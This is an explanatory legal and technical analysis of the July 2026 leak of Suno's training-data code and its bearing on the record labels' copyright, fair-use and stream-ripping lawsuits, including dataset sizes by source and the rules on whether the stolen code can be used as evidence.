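# What the July 2026 Suno training-data leak means for the music copyright lawsuits

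## Suno, the record labels and the lawsuits before the leak

Suno, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, sells an artificial intelligence service that turns a written description of a song into a finished audio file, vocals included. In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in federal court for copying their recordings to build that service. On 15 July 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on Suno source code that an intruder had taken in a breach in November 2025. The code names several of the places from which Suno collected audio.

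How much those names matter depends on what Suno had already conceded by July 2026 and on some copyright rules that apply only to recorded music.

### How a music model uses recordings

Suno opened a test version in July 2023, at first through a channel on the chat platform Discord. Users can request a jazz song about New York, for example, optionally add lyrics, and receive two versions within seconds. Ten songs a day are free, and subscribers pay $8 or $24 a month to make more and use them commercially. Investors valued the company at $5.4 billion in 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI*.

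Suno's model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train it by passing recordings through it while an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters, until it can produce audio with similar patterns. They don't write rules about what jazz sounds like. In its answer to the labels' complaint, Suno (2024) described the result of this training as a complex collection of statistical insights, for example about how the drum beat typically varies from country to hip-hop.

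Training a model on recordings requires copying them onto the computers that do the training. US law gives the owner of a recording the exclusive right to reproduce it, so every copy made in the process needs either the owner's permission or a legal exception.

UMG and Sony Music's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges four steps between an original recording and Suno's model. Its first example is Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", which the labels say Universal owns. The labels put recordings on artists' official YouTube channels for people to stream. Suno allegedly used programs called YT-DL and YT-DLP to save the audio as permanent files, a practice known as stream ripping, along with the descriptive data attached to it. According to the complaint, Suno then removes technical flaws and unwanted content and converts the files to a standard format. In the third step, it makes more copies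 and encodes them in a form that the model can process. Finally, Suno allegedly trains the model by running each encoded copy through it with millions of others, which changes the model's parameters a little each time.

It is less certain than the example suggests that Berry's own recording was used this way. The labels had typed the song's lyrics into Suno with a description of 1950s rock and roll, and one result had a chorus with the original's distinctive rhythm and a similar melodic shape. They concluded that Berry's recording must have been in the training data. Suno replied that Spotify carries hundreds of recordings of "Johnny B. Goode" and that countless versions share the same rhythm and melody. That is a fair objection to the labels' inference but a weak defence, since Suno conceded in the same document that many Universal recordings were probably in the data.

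The two sides also disagree about what remains of a recording after training. Suno says its model is not a library of samples to be stitched together. The labels say the model is "overfitted", meaning that it fits its training examples so closely that it sometimes repeats parts of them. They argue that Suno is liable either way, because it infringed when it copied the recordings.

### Who owns what in a song

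A recorded song carries two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the notes, chords and lyrics, and the other covers the sound recording, meaning one particular recorded performance. If two bands record the same new song, there are three copyrights, one in the song and one in each recording. Music publishers generally own or administer compositions, and record labels do the same for recordings. Suno says Universal has no claim to the composition "Johnny B. Goode", which apparently belongs to two unrelated publishers.

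The labels sue over recordings only, and a recording's copyright is unusually narrow. Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act lets the owner forbid duplication of the actual sounds on the recording, but not an imitation made from scratch, however close. Suno's lawyers cite Taylor Swift, who could re-record her old albums even though someone else owned the original recordings.

Because of this rule, the labels' suit targets the copying they say Suno did to train its model. The labels complain that Suno can generate vocals that an ABBA fan would struggle to tell from the band's own, but a sound-alike that contains none of ABBA's actual audio does not infringe the copyright in ABBA's recordings. They therefore say they are not currently alleging that Suno's outputs infringe, though they reserve the right to do so if they find outputs that recapture pieces of their recordings. They cite the resemblances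 as evidence that Suno trained on their catalogues.

Suno's lawyers predicted that this concession would be fatal to the labels' case. They argued that a company may lawfully make copies that nobody outside it hears if it uses them to produce something non-infringing. The labels argue that it doesn't matter who hears the copies. On either view, the case is about Suno's collection and processing of audio, which is also the part of its work that the leaked code concerns.

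### The first suit, June 2024 to July 2026

The dispute began on 25 April 2024, when the Recording Industry Association of America, the labels' trade body, sent Suno a letter telling it to stop using the labels' recordings and to hand over a complete list of its training material. Suno refused and treated the contents of its training data as confidential.

Without a list of the recordings Suno had trained on, the labels had to guess which ones it had used. They wrote prompts that combined a decade, a genre and a description of an artist, and listened for outputs that closely resembled a known recording. UMG and Sony Music's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Leave to Amend* (2026) describes this process as highly manual and says they could never have repeated it for a catalogue of millions. The labels identified 560 recordings this way and presented them as a sample when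 they filed *UMG Recordings v. Suno* on 24 June 2024. The case went to Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV in Massachusetts.

Suno's answer, filed on 1 August 2024, was more forthcoming than its refusal in April. Its lawyers wrote that Suno had trained its model on tens of millions of recordings, which "presumably included" recordings that the labels owned. They said the training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality that are accessible on ...", but that Suno had respected paywalls and password protections. The answer did not name any websites. On the same day, Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, defended the practice in a blog post, which Currier (2024) excerpted in *AI Startup Suno Claims “Fair Use” Copyright Doctrine Allows Training*. Shulman argued that "learning is not infringing", while acknowledging that major labels own some of what is on the open internet.

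Suno pleaded fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying, rather than denying the allegation. Its lawyers relied on cases about intermediate copies, which a company makes behind the scenes while developing a different product. In those cases, courts allowed Google to scan whole libraries to build a searchable index of books, and the games company Accolade to copy Sega's software to make competing games. Suno also accused the labels of copyright misuse, which means using copyrights to suppress competition beyond what the law allows. A court that agreed would refuse to enforce the copyrights until the misuse ended.

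Suno had conceded the kind of thing it copied, but it had not confirmed any of the 560 titles or told the labels where the files came from or how it got them. Its lawyers' claim that the case was "not a 'whodunnit'" was therefore only partly true. Those questions were left for discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence and answer the other's questions. The judge's timetable, published in *Judge Saylor IV issues scheduling order in UMG Recordings v. Suno* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), lists the usual tools: requests for documents, written questions (interrogatories), requests that the other side admit particular facts, and depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath.

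During discovery, the labels' experts began inspecting Suno's source code on 26 February 2025 and its training data on 15 April. They inspected the data in a secure room at the office of Suno's lawyers. In May, Suno disclosed in reply to an interrogatory that it had downloaded audio from YouTube.

That disclosure led to the first of two requests to widen the case. On 19 September 2025, the labels asked permission to add a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Record Labels Ask to Add ‘Stream Ripping’ Claim in AI Music Suit* (2025). Bypassing it would be a separate offence from copying, under a different section of the law. Two months later Warner settled with Suno and left the suit, so "the labels" from then on means Universal and Sony.

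The labels' other request, made on 21 May 2026, was to add 61,026 recordings to the original 560. Over the winter their experts had computed a fingerprint, a short code that identifies a piece of audio, for each file in Suno's training data, and had the firm Audible Magic compare the fingerprints with its database of commercial recordings. They reported matches with millions of recordings from Universal and Sony affiliates, and the 61,026 were taken from these. Suno (2026) objected that the labels would have to prove they owned every added recording, often from contracts decades old, and that this would delay the fair use decision indefinitely. Its lawyers suggested a separate lawsuit instead.

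In June 2024 the labels also sued Suno's rival Udio in New York, in a case called *UMG Recordings v. Uncharted Labs* after Udio's corporate name. Udio has the same lead law firm as Suno and pleads fair use in the same words. Universal and Warner made deals with Udio in late 2025, but Sony continued its suit and in May 2026 asked to add 30,442 recordings. On 29 June Judge Alvin K. Hellerstein refused and limited the case to the 333 works still in it. Sony had a right to sue over all its recordings, he wrote, but "there is no requirement that it be done in this lawsuit". On 2 July Suno submitted the ruling to Saylor in its own case, Music Business Worldwide reported.

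Both requests in the Suno case were still pending when the leak became public two weeks later. Saylor ruled on them together on 18 August, allowing the stream-ripping claim to be added but not the 61,026 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. Following the hint about a separate lawsuit, the labels filed a second suit on 18 September over more than 60,000 recordings.

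### Fair use, and what counts as proved

Fair use is a defence, so it matters only if there is copying to excuse. The Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use: a commercial use that serves the same purpose as the original is harder to excuse than one that does something new with it.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work: creative works such as songs lie closer to the core of what copyright protects than factual ones do.
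3. The amount taken: copying a whole work, or its most important part, weighs more heavily against the copier than copying a small piece.
4. The effect on the market: a use that cuts into sales of the original, or into its value for licensing, is less likely to be fair.

Judges weigh these four factors together, without a fixed formula. The labels argue that all four go against Suno. Suno has little room to argue on two of them, because songs are plainly creative and its lawyers have not suggested that it trained on excerpts. The dispute will therefore likely center on the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market.

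Reports about the case often confuse allegations with admissions. An allegation is a claim that one side has yet to prove. The four training steps above are allegations, at least as the labels describe them. An admission is a fact that the other side accepts. When Suno answered the complaint, it had to admit or deny each part, or plead that it lacked the knowledge to do either, which counts as a denial. It admitted to training on tens of millions of recordings, so the labels no longer have to prove that. In a new answer of 1 September 2026, Suno (2026) made the same kind of admission about getting audio from YouTube.

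No judge or jury has yet weighed the evidence and decided the facts on the main questions between Suno and the labels. Saylor's August order on stream ripping did not do so, because at that stage a judge must assume that the factual allegations are true and ask only whether they would add up to a valid claim. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, Saylor (2026) called the claim plausible and added that deciding whether Suno circumvented anything would need "a developed factual record". Loeb & Loeb report in *Justice v. Suno* (2026) that the judge in a proposed class action by independent artists, led by the country singer Tony Justice, also declined in August to dismiss a stream-ripping claim, which likewise left the facts undecided.

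Both sides expect the fair-use question to come up at summary judgment, a ruling a judge can make without a trial when the material facts are not in dispute. Saylor has written that such a ruling will probably resolve the main issue in the first suit. The January 2025 timetable set a deadline of 5 December 2025 for the motions, which has since moved to 9 April 2027.

No US court had ruled on fair use in any of the Suno cases when the leak appeared, and none had by early December 2026. A Munich court ruled against Suno on 31 July 2026, in a case that the German collecting society GEMA had brought over six well-known compositions. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes that decision, which was made under German law, concerned an exception for text and data mining, and does not bind a judge in Massachusetts. The latest development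 in Massachusetts is a motion of 30 October, which PayAuthors summarised in *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno wants the second suit to wait until Saylor has decided summary judgment in the first.

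## What the leaked files show and do not show

All the leaked figures come from one 404 Media article, *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*. A hacker shared source code and other internal data with the site, and its reporters described what they saw. Other outlets repeated the figures, so their coverage isn't independent confirmation. The code appears to date from 2023 and 2024, when Suno launched its service and the labels first sued.

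The hacker, who uses the name ellie.191, claims to have got into Suno through one employee, using Shai-Hulud, a worm that collects developers' logins. *Suno Data Breach* (2026), an entry in Have I Been Pwned's public register of stolen data, reports that the breach included 55.3 million email addresses and tens of thousands of payment records, some with home addresses and the last four digits of a card. Suno's statement, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals*, described a "limited security incident" in November 2025 that exposed mainly old code, and said that "no sensitive personal information was compromised". That is hard to reconcile with the payment records unless "sensitive" has a narrow legal meaning.

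Suno repeated its position that its models were trained on publicly available music files from "third-party websites on the open Internet". It did not dispute that the code was its own. Suno said the code is "no longer in use", which may well be true, but the first suit is about recordings that Suno copied before June 2024, so old code is the relevant kind.

### What 404 Media found in the code

One file contains comments, which are notes that programmers write for each other and the computer ignores. They list seven sources that Suno would pull from: "genius_hq, youtube_music, freesound, jamendo, imp, deezer, ytm_tagged". They also include the words "non-music will be filtered out". A file called "youtube_music" records 2,013,545 music clips ingested as of its last update. Comments in another file give the size, in hours, of nine datasets that Suno had created.

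| Label in the code | Apparent source | Hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ytm_tagged | YouTube Music | 152,162 | 39.9% |
| youtube_music | YouTube Music | 113,879 | 29.8% |
| pond5_music | Pond5, a stock library owned by Shutterstock | 62,117 | 16.3% |
| imslp | International Music Score Library Project, an online archive of mostly classical music | 19,514 | 5.1% |
| genius_hq | Genius, a lyrics site | 17,615 | 4.6% |
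| deezer | Deezer, a subscription streaming service | 12,287 | 3.2% |
| jamendo | Jamendo, a music licensing platform in Luxembourg | 3,726 | 1.0% |
| free sound | Freesound, a library of sound clips | 410 | 0.1% |
| musescore_lyrics | MuseScore, a sheet music site | 103 | under 0.1% |
| **Total** | | **381,813** | **100%** |

The nine datasets contain almost 44 years of audio. About 70% of the hours carry a YouTube label, assuming that "ytm" stands for YouTube Music, which is the natural reading, though 404 Media doesn't say so. Nobody has reported what the tags in "ytm_tagged" were, though Suno says it does not use artist names as a category of training metadata.

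Pond5 accounts for twice as many hours as Deezer and Genius combined, though headlines about the leak usually mentioned those two. Jamendo's share is small, at 3,726 hours. Jamendo had sued Suno on 29 June over a dataset of roughly 55,600 tracks, and the leaked hours spread over that many tracks would average about four minutes each.

404 Media also described code that searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, apparently so that Suno could get vocals without instruments. Other code suggested that Suno reached YouTube through proxies from a company called Bright Data. A proxy is a computer that relays requests, so the website receives the proxy's address instead of the sender's. Spreading requests over many proxies makes a large scraping operation harder to detect. The labels base their circumvention claim on a separate act, defeating YouTube's rolling cipher, which scrambles file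 addresses in a way that keeps changing.

The largest amount of audio that 404 Media mentions comes from podcasts rather than songs. Suno used an online tool called PodcastIndex to identify about 420,000 podcasts with at least five half-hour episodes each, and tried to download roughly a million hours of them. It probably planned to take five half-hour episodes from each podcast, which would total 1.05 million hours. That would have been more than two and a half times as much audio as the nine datasets combined, which do not include podcasts. 404 Media does not say how much of the podcast audio Suno managed to download.

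### How many songs is that?

The 2,013,545 clips in "youtube_music" total 113,879 hours, an average of about 204 seconds, or 3 minutes 24 seconds, per clip. That is the length of a whole song, though the word "clip" suggests a fragment.

The two numbers come from different files, and one may be more recent than the other. If the collection grew in between, the average is wrong, but it would have to be nearly seven times too high for the true average to be 30 seconds. For comparison, CDM's *Music in training sets is the new Spotify Wrapped* (2026) quotes the size of an unrelated list of YouTube music as 12,320,916 tracks with a total length of 91 years, or about 233 seconds per track. Suno's clips were therefore probably mostly complete tracks.

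At 204 seconds per song, the nine datasets together would hold about 6.8 million songs. This figure is rough, mainly because the datasets may overlap. "ytm_tagged" could be a later version of "youtube_music" with descriptions added. If it contains everything in the earlier set, the distinct audio falls to about 268,000 hours, or 4.7 million songs. The same song could also appear in both the YouTube and Deezer datasets. Short items such as sound effects raise the count, since more of them fit into an hour.

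Even the higher estimate is well below the tens of millions of recordings that Suno conceded in its 2024 answer to the labels' complaint. Suno gave the same order of magnitude in its September 2026 answer. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the leaked datasets cover about a third of the total at most. The rest may have come after those comments, or from datasets that the hacker never took or never shared. 404 Media wrote only that the files give the scope of "at least some of the scraping".

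The leak therefore adds information about where some of the music came from, and in what proportions, but does not prove that Suno copied more than it had admitted. Loudest's *Suno Urges Court To Block UMG And Sony's Bid to Add 61,000* reports that the company wanted to keep even its total count of training files confidential because disclosure could hurt its competitive position. The labels replied that Suno had already publicly acknowledged tens of millions.

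### Did Suno take millions of tracks from Deezer?

404 Media's article opens by reporting that Suno scraped millions of songs and lyrics from a list of platforms that includes Deezer. The figures fit that claim for the platforms combined. MusicRadar's headline, *Suno scraped millions of songs from YouTube, Deezer and stock music libraries*, names three kinds of source, and Mixmag's, *AI music generator Suno scraped "millions of songs" from YouTube and Deezer*, names only two. These shorter lists could easily be misread as "millions of Deezer tracks", which the leak doesn't support.

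The only published quantity for Deezer is 12,287 hours. That is about 217,000 full songs at 204 seconds each, or about 1.5 million tracks if Suno collected only a 30-second preview of each.

The preview theory is plausible because Deezer made 30-second extracts available to people without a paid subscription. Deezer's *Introduction* to its developer site says that people with a free account or none hear these extracts when they pick a song in an app built on its service, while paying subscribers get the full track. Deezer also tells developers that for legal reasons its API, the interface through which their programs request data, cannot supply the audio file itself.

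Deezer doesn't date those pages, so they may not describe 2023 exactly. Documentation for two unofficial programming tools provides further evidence. As of April 2024, deezer-python's *Track* listed a "preview" field for every track. Docs.rs' *deezer 0.1.0* describes this field as the address of a file with the first 30 seconds of the song. A program could therefore have worked through Deezer's catalogue and saved previews without a subscription, within Deezer's limit on the rate of requests.

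Suno could still have obtained full songs. It could have used a paid account, and Deezer's rules had an exception for mixes, radio-like streams that played whole tracks to anyone through a web plug-in. 404 Media said the files did not show clearly how Suno had scraped any platform other than YouTube.

Whether Suno copied Deezer's free previews or full songs matters for its credibility, because its lawyers told the court in 2024 that it respected paywalls and password protections. Music Business Worldwide contrasted that claim with the leak, noting that both Deezer and Pond5 require payment for access. Deezer's previews were free, however, so copying them would not necessarily contradict what Suno told the court. Full songs taken through a subscriber's account would be much harder to reconcile with that claim, but nobody outside the case can yet say which Suno copied.

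It is similarly unclear what Suno took from Pond5. At ordinary song length, 62,117 hours would be about 1.1 million tracks, and Pond5 advertises 2.5 million, so 404 Media had good reason to write that Suno seemed to have taken a substantial portion of the library. But stock libraries generally let shoppers listen to samples before they buy, and the number of hours doesn't show whether the audio came from those samples, the files that customers pay for, or both.

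### Where could Genius audio have come from?

Suno had 17,615 hours of material labeled "genius_hq". This is the strangest label on the list, because Genius is a site for reading lyrics. Its API documentation, Genius' *Getting Started*, describes a song as a document that usually consists of lyrics. As of April 2024, the documentation showed developers how to request information about a song, its artist and readers' annotations, but offered no way to request audio.

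404 Media noted that Apple Music subscribers can play tracks and samples through the Genius site, which is one possible route. Suno may instead have used Genius as an index. The data that Genius returns for a song include links to the recording on other sites, and the documentation for LyricsGenius, a tool for retrieving that data, has a short example program that extracts each song's YouTube link. *Get Song Media* (Almuiña) describes a similar tool that returns the link along with its provider, such as YouTube or Spotify. Recordings matched to their lyrics would be useful to a company that wanted its model to sing. If Suno followed the YouTube links, YouTube's share of the nine datasets would rise from 70% to 74%. That Suno used Genius this way is a guess based on what the tools could do, and no reported line of Suno's code confirms it.

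Deezer, YouTube, Genius and Pond5 might be able to clarify some of this, but the main press accounts carry no comment from them. Deezer is usually vocal about AI music. Its April 2026 announcement, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, described Deezer as the only streaming platform to have signed a global statement on AI training. YouTube did not comment when The Atlantic reported in September 2025 that developers had copied millions of YouTube videos into training datasets, according to The Decoder's *Tech's data double standard*, although mass downloading breaks YouTube's terms of service.

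### From a line of code to a trained model

Mixmag wrote that over two million music clips "were used to train" Suno's models. The evidence for that number is a note that Suno had ingested the clips. MusicRadar similarly wrote that the data suggest Suno trained its vocal models on the results of the a cappella searches. Both statements may be true, but they go beyond what 404 Media reported.

A company can list a source in its code without ever downloading from it. It can download recordings and then discard them because they are duplicates, sound bad, or turn out to be interviews. It can also use recordings to train an experimental model that it never releases. The comment about filtering out non-music suggests that Suno discarded some material.

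A mention in code does not prove that Suno obtained the audio. For podcasts, the published evidence shows only that Suno looked for them and tried to download them. The evidence is stronger for the nine datasets, which 404 Media describes as already created by Suno. For "youtube_music", there is also the count of ingested clips. The running times alone would not be enough, because they can be added up from a catalogue before anything is downloaded. Taken together, though, the evidence makes it reasonable to conclude that Suno had the audio in the nine datasets.

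The press accounts mention no file that connects a dataset to a particular Suno release, so it is unclear whether that audio shaped a model that customers used. Suno admitted in September 2026 that it obtained audio from YouTube for use as training data. The labels also say that fingerprinting matched the 61,026 recordings they tried to add to the first suit to audio in Suno's training data. Neither the admission nor the labels' claim settles whether Suno trained on material from Deezer, Genius or Pond5, and Suno's public statement refers only to unnamed third-party websites.

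The published figures also count hours and clips rather than titles, so nobody can use them to work out how many of the recordings belong to Universal or Sony, or whether Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" is among them.

### Two earlier disclosures

The leak was the third time in a year that outsiders had brought training data for music models to public attention. The first came from the International Confederation of Music Publishers (ICMP), a trade body in Brussels, which spent about two years compiling a dossier on AI companies and shared it with the trade magazine Billboard. Billboard published a story about it in September 2025. According to The Decoder, the dossier included private datasets that purportedly show Suno and Udio scraping YouTube.

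The labels soon used ICMP's datasets, arguing in their proposed complaint of 19 September 2025 that these "demonstrate the illegal scraping of copyrighted sound recordings from YouTube by Suno" (Music Business Worldwide, *Inspired by Anthropic's $1.5B book piracy payout, record labels accuse Suno of*, 2025). So the YouTube part of 404 Media's story had been public for ten months, and Suno had told the labels much the same in discovery in May 2025.

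The evidence in the dossier varied in quality. The Decoder points out that some of the evidence Billboard listed consisted of chatbots "admitting" what their makers had trained them on. Such statements are very weak evidence, because a language model produces plausible text and has no reliable record of its own training data. The Suno datasets are stronger evidence, but The Decoder's word "purportedly" is fair because ICMP kept them private. Specific labels and quantities strengthen 404 Media's report, as does the company's response that the code was outdated.

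The Atlantic made the second disclosure in June 2026, when its reporter Alex Reisner identified four music datasets circulating among AI developers and the magazine made them searchable, so an artist could type in a name and see which songs were included. Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared among AI* gives their sizes as roughly 12 million and 9 million tracks for the two largest and just over 100,000 each for the other two. Developers had downloaded each one several thousand times.

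Those databases have the titles that the published Suno figures lack, but for the most part nobody knows which companies used them. The Atlantic identified Google and Stability AI as users of tracks from one of the smaller sets, the Free Music Archive. With an earlier search tool for YouTube videos, it warned that a video's presence in a dataset does not mean that an AI company trained on it. beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025) reproduces that warning. Likewise, a musician who finds a song in the new databases cannot conclude from that alone that Suno used it.

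The largest of the four, LAION-DISCO-12M, is the list of 91 years of YouTube tracks mentioned above. The German nonprofit LAION released it for research in November 2024, too late to be the source for most of the code that 404 Media saw. It contains only links and descriptions, so a developer who wants the recordings still has to get them from YouTube.

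## Whether the leak gives the courts evidence they lacked

Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Suno's leaked code would easily pass that test, but whether it would change a judge's or jury's mind depends on what each party could already prove.

A leaked file might be new evidence that lets a party prove something it otherwise could not, or it might only corroborate a fact that other evidence already supports or publicise one that the parties already know. The same file can be new to some claimants but not to others. Universal and Sony learned little from a dataset called "youtube_music" because Suno had told them about YouTube fourteen months earlier. A small music publisher with no lawsuit under way had not heard this from Suno, and could learn from the same files whom to sue.

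### What the labels had before the leak

Suno told the labels in its May 2025 interrogatory answers that it had downloaded audio from YouTube using open-source tools such as YT-DL and YT-DLP, according to Saylor's August 2026 order. Rule 33 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to answer interrogatories under oath, and the other side can use the answers as evidence. The labels therefore already had better evidence about YouTube than the leaked code, because Suno had provided it in this case and nobody needs to prove where it came from.

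The labels also had access to the training data. On 31 March 2025 the court approved a protocol for inspecting it, which let the labels use Audible Magic to identify recordings that might be theirs. They could not begin until the two sides agreed on the technical details in October.

Each side blames the other for the delay. The labels say in their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Leave to Amend Complaint* (UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment, 2026) that Suno agreed to the fingerprinting in June 2025 and withdrew its consent eleven days later. Suno (2026) counters that the labels' early plans would have given them broad live access to its business systems and sent its data to an outside company with little oversight. Suno also objected that the fingerprinting would reveal how much of its data came from the labels' competitors, and the labels eventually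 agreed to exclude those results.

The scan ran from 3 November 2025 to 2 January 2026, and the fingerprinting alone took the labels' experts two weeks in the secure room. For every match, the results listed the artist, the title, the recording's international code number and the company that had supplied the recording to Audible Magic.

A match is strong evidence that Suno had a copy of a particular recording. Suno would have trouble attacking the method, since it uses Audible Magic to screen music its users upload. But the company that supplied a recording to the database doesn't necessarily own the US copyright in it. According to Suno, the labels asked it during the negotiations to concede that they owned whatever the scan found. Suno hasn't conceded this, so the labels still have to prove they own each recording.

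A fingerprint also doesn't show where Suno got a file. The published parts of the leak do list sources, but not titles.

Suno has since confirmed the main facts in a pleading filed on 20 October, which PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) summarises. Suno admits that it built its models by showing the program millions of recordings, and that it used YT-DLP to obtain audio from YouTube for use as training data. It denies that this was unlawful and disputes the labels' account of what YouTube intended its technology to do. It says it doesn't know whether the labels own the 60,202 recordings in the second suit.

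The labels won't need a witness or leaked material to prove the points that Suno admits. Suno still contests the claims, relying first on fair use and also pleading copyright misuse, licence, invalid registrations and expired time limits. It also argues that the labels have no standing to bring the circumvention claim.

### Why the leak may change little for the labels

The argument that the leak hardly matters to Universal and Sony has four steps:

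1. To establish infringement, the labels must prove that they own valid copyrights and that Suno copied the recordings. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), which Suno's lawyers cite.
2. The labels already have good evidence of copying. Suno has admitted it in general terms, and the fingerprint scan supplies the titles.
3. The published leak contains nothing about ownership. A count of hours can't show who holds the rights in a particular recording from 1958.
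4. The remaining disputes depend on other evidence. Fair use will turn largely on the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market, and the circumvention claim on how YouTube's cipher and the download tools work.

Most of this is hard to contest, since Suno wrote in June 2026 that it had never denied training on tens of millions of recordings, potentially including the labels'. That wasn't an admission that it had trained on any particular title, but the published leak doesn't identify titles either.

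The claim that the remaining disputes depend on other evidence is the weak point, because it assumes that nothing in the leaked code bears on why Suno copied music or how it got past websites' defences. When the story broke, Music Business Worldwide's headline instead described the leak as "potentially strengthening" the labels' case.

### What the labels could still gain

The best argument that the leak adds new evidence begins with the sources other than YouTube. In their amended complaint of 25 August 2026, UMG and Sony Music allege that Suno acquired "many (if not all)" of the copyrighted recordings in its training data from YouTube. If Suno trained on the other leaked datasets, it probably did not get all of those recordings from YouTube.

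The labels may already have known about Deezer and Genius. Saylor's account of the interrogatory answers mentions only YouTube, but he had no reason to list other sources in a ruling about YouTube. If Suno's answers left out Deezer and Genius, and it had trained on audio from them, Rule 26(e) required it to correct the omission. The leak would then be important because the labels could seek sanctions for incomplete answers. If Suno had named both sources, the labels would learn nothing new from the leak.

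Even in the first case, the extra sources might not add many of the labels' recordings. Jamendo and Freesound mostly carry independent or amateur work, and Pond5 is a stock library. Deezer and Genius are more likely sources of Universal and Sony recordings, but their two datasets make up less than 8% of the hours in the leaked list. A copy of a recording also infringes the same right whichever website it came from. A new source therefore matters mainly if Suno bypassed a separate protection to reach it, or if the way Suno obtained the music affects fair use.

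The code also contains evidence of engineering choices. 404 Media described searches for a cappella versions, a filter for non-music and the use of Bright Data's proxies. The labels could argue that Suno chose recordings for their musical value and expected YouTube to object to mass downloading. The proxies are the best support for the second point, but only by inference. The labels could ask Suno's engineers under oath why they used proxies, and the answers would probably be more useful than the code alone.

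The Deezer and Pond5 datasets also seem inconsistent with Suno's 2024 statement that it had respected paywalls, unless they hold free previews. The labels' experts could probably check this from the length of the Deezer files. Files of 30 seconds are likely to be previews, but Suno would have to explain how it obtained four-minute files without bypassing a paywall.

The leak is probably most useful to Universal and Sony as a checklist. They had asked Suno for the code for its models and for its training data. It is unclear whether that request covered old download scripts. After 15 July, they could compare the file names in 404 Media's article with what Suno had shown them and demand anything that was missing. They had eleven weeks to do this, because fact discovery in the first suit was due to close on 30 September, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jamendo drops its copyright infringement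 lawsuit against Suno*.

### Could a court admit the stolen code?

The leak probably gives the courts evidence they lacked, if the party offering it had no part in the theft and can prove that it is genuine. The labels might, for example, want to show a jury the file that lists "12,287 hours of deezer".

The labels would first have to authenticate the leaked code. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what its proponent claims. The hacker would make a poor witness, because testifying could mean confessing to a crime and the hacker could have altered the file. But a Suno engineer might recognise the code in a deposition, and the rule also allows proof from an item's contents and distinctive characteristics. Suno's public description of the code as old and out of use would also help, because it comes close to conceding that the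 code is real. The labels could also send Suno a formal request to admit that the code is genuine, under Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure.

Hearsay is a second obstacle. Courts generally exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. Rule 801(d)(2) exempts an opposing party's own statements, including those its employees made about their work while employed there. A Suno engineer's comment about the size of a dataset fits that exemption if the labels can show that an employee wrote it. The working parts of the code mostly raise no hearsay problem, because a command to download a file isn't an assertion.

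404 Media's article is much harder to admit as evidence. If a party offers it to prove what the code contains, it is hearsay from reporters describing files they saw. Rule 1002 also normally requires a party proving a document's contents to produce the document or a reliable copy. The article therefore gives a claimant who has never seen the code a good lead but very little trial evidence.

The theft itself may not be much of an obstacle to using the leaked material in court. Criminal defendants can often exclude evidence that the police seized unlawfully, but that rule exists to restrain the government. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let federal prosecutors keep papers that private individuals had stolen from a man's office, because no federal official had taken part in the theft. In *United States v. Janis* (1976), a tax case, the Court observed that it had never used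 the exclusionary rule to keep evidence out of a civil proceeding. Neither case involved hacked material in a lawsuit between companies, but they leave little basis for a general rule against stolen evidence between private parties. Congress has created narrower bans, including section 2515 of the federal criminal code, which covers unlawfully intercepted phone calls and conversations but not source code copied from a company's storage.

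Judges can still punish litigants who took part in a theft, under the inherent power to sanction bad-faith conduct that the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991). In *Xyngular v. Schenkel* (2018), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a shareholder's claims because he had obtained internal company documents through an insider before the litigation. That decision doesn't bind courts in Massachusetts, but it would worry any lawyer thinking of contacting ellie.191. Someone who knowingly acquires stolen code may also face a claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Reading a news article carries no comparable risk, and no source suggests that the labels or any other claimant helped with the breach.

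The labels could more simply request the same files from Suno under Rule 34 of the civil rules, and they can now identify some of them by name. Suno could object that a request was too broad or too late, but the files would come from its own records, so the theft would no longer matter. The files would also be easier to authenticate. In *Orr v. Bank of America* (2002), another federal appeals court noted that documents a party has produced in discovery count as authentic when the opposing party offers them as evidence.

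The labels must keep what they see in discovery confidential, so they can't describe Suno's training data to journalists, musicians or other companies with possible claims. The leak made information about that data public.

### The lawsuits that rely on the leak

The labels filed their amended complaint on 25 August, almost six weeks after 404 Media's article. In the passages on YouTube, they rely on Suno's interrogatory answers and the datasets that ICMP gave to Billboard, and don't cite the leak. This may be because they didn't need it. But they also had little reason to rewrite the new claim, because they had drafted it in September 2025 and Saylor had just given them permission to add it.

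Other claimants did use the leak. A complaint needs factual allegations that raise the claim "above the speculative level", a Supreme Court phrase that Saylor quotes, but it doesn't need admissible evidence. A plaintiff can therefore use a news article to start a case and then seek the underlying files in discovery.

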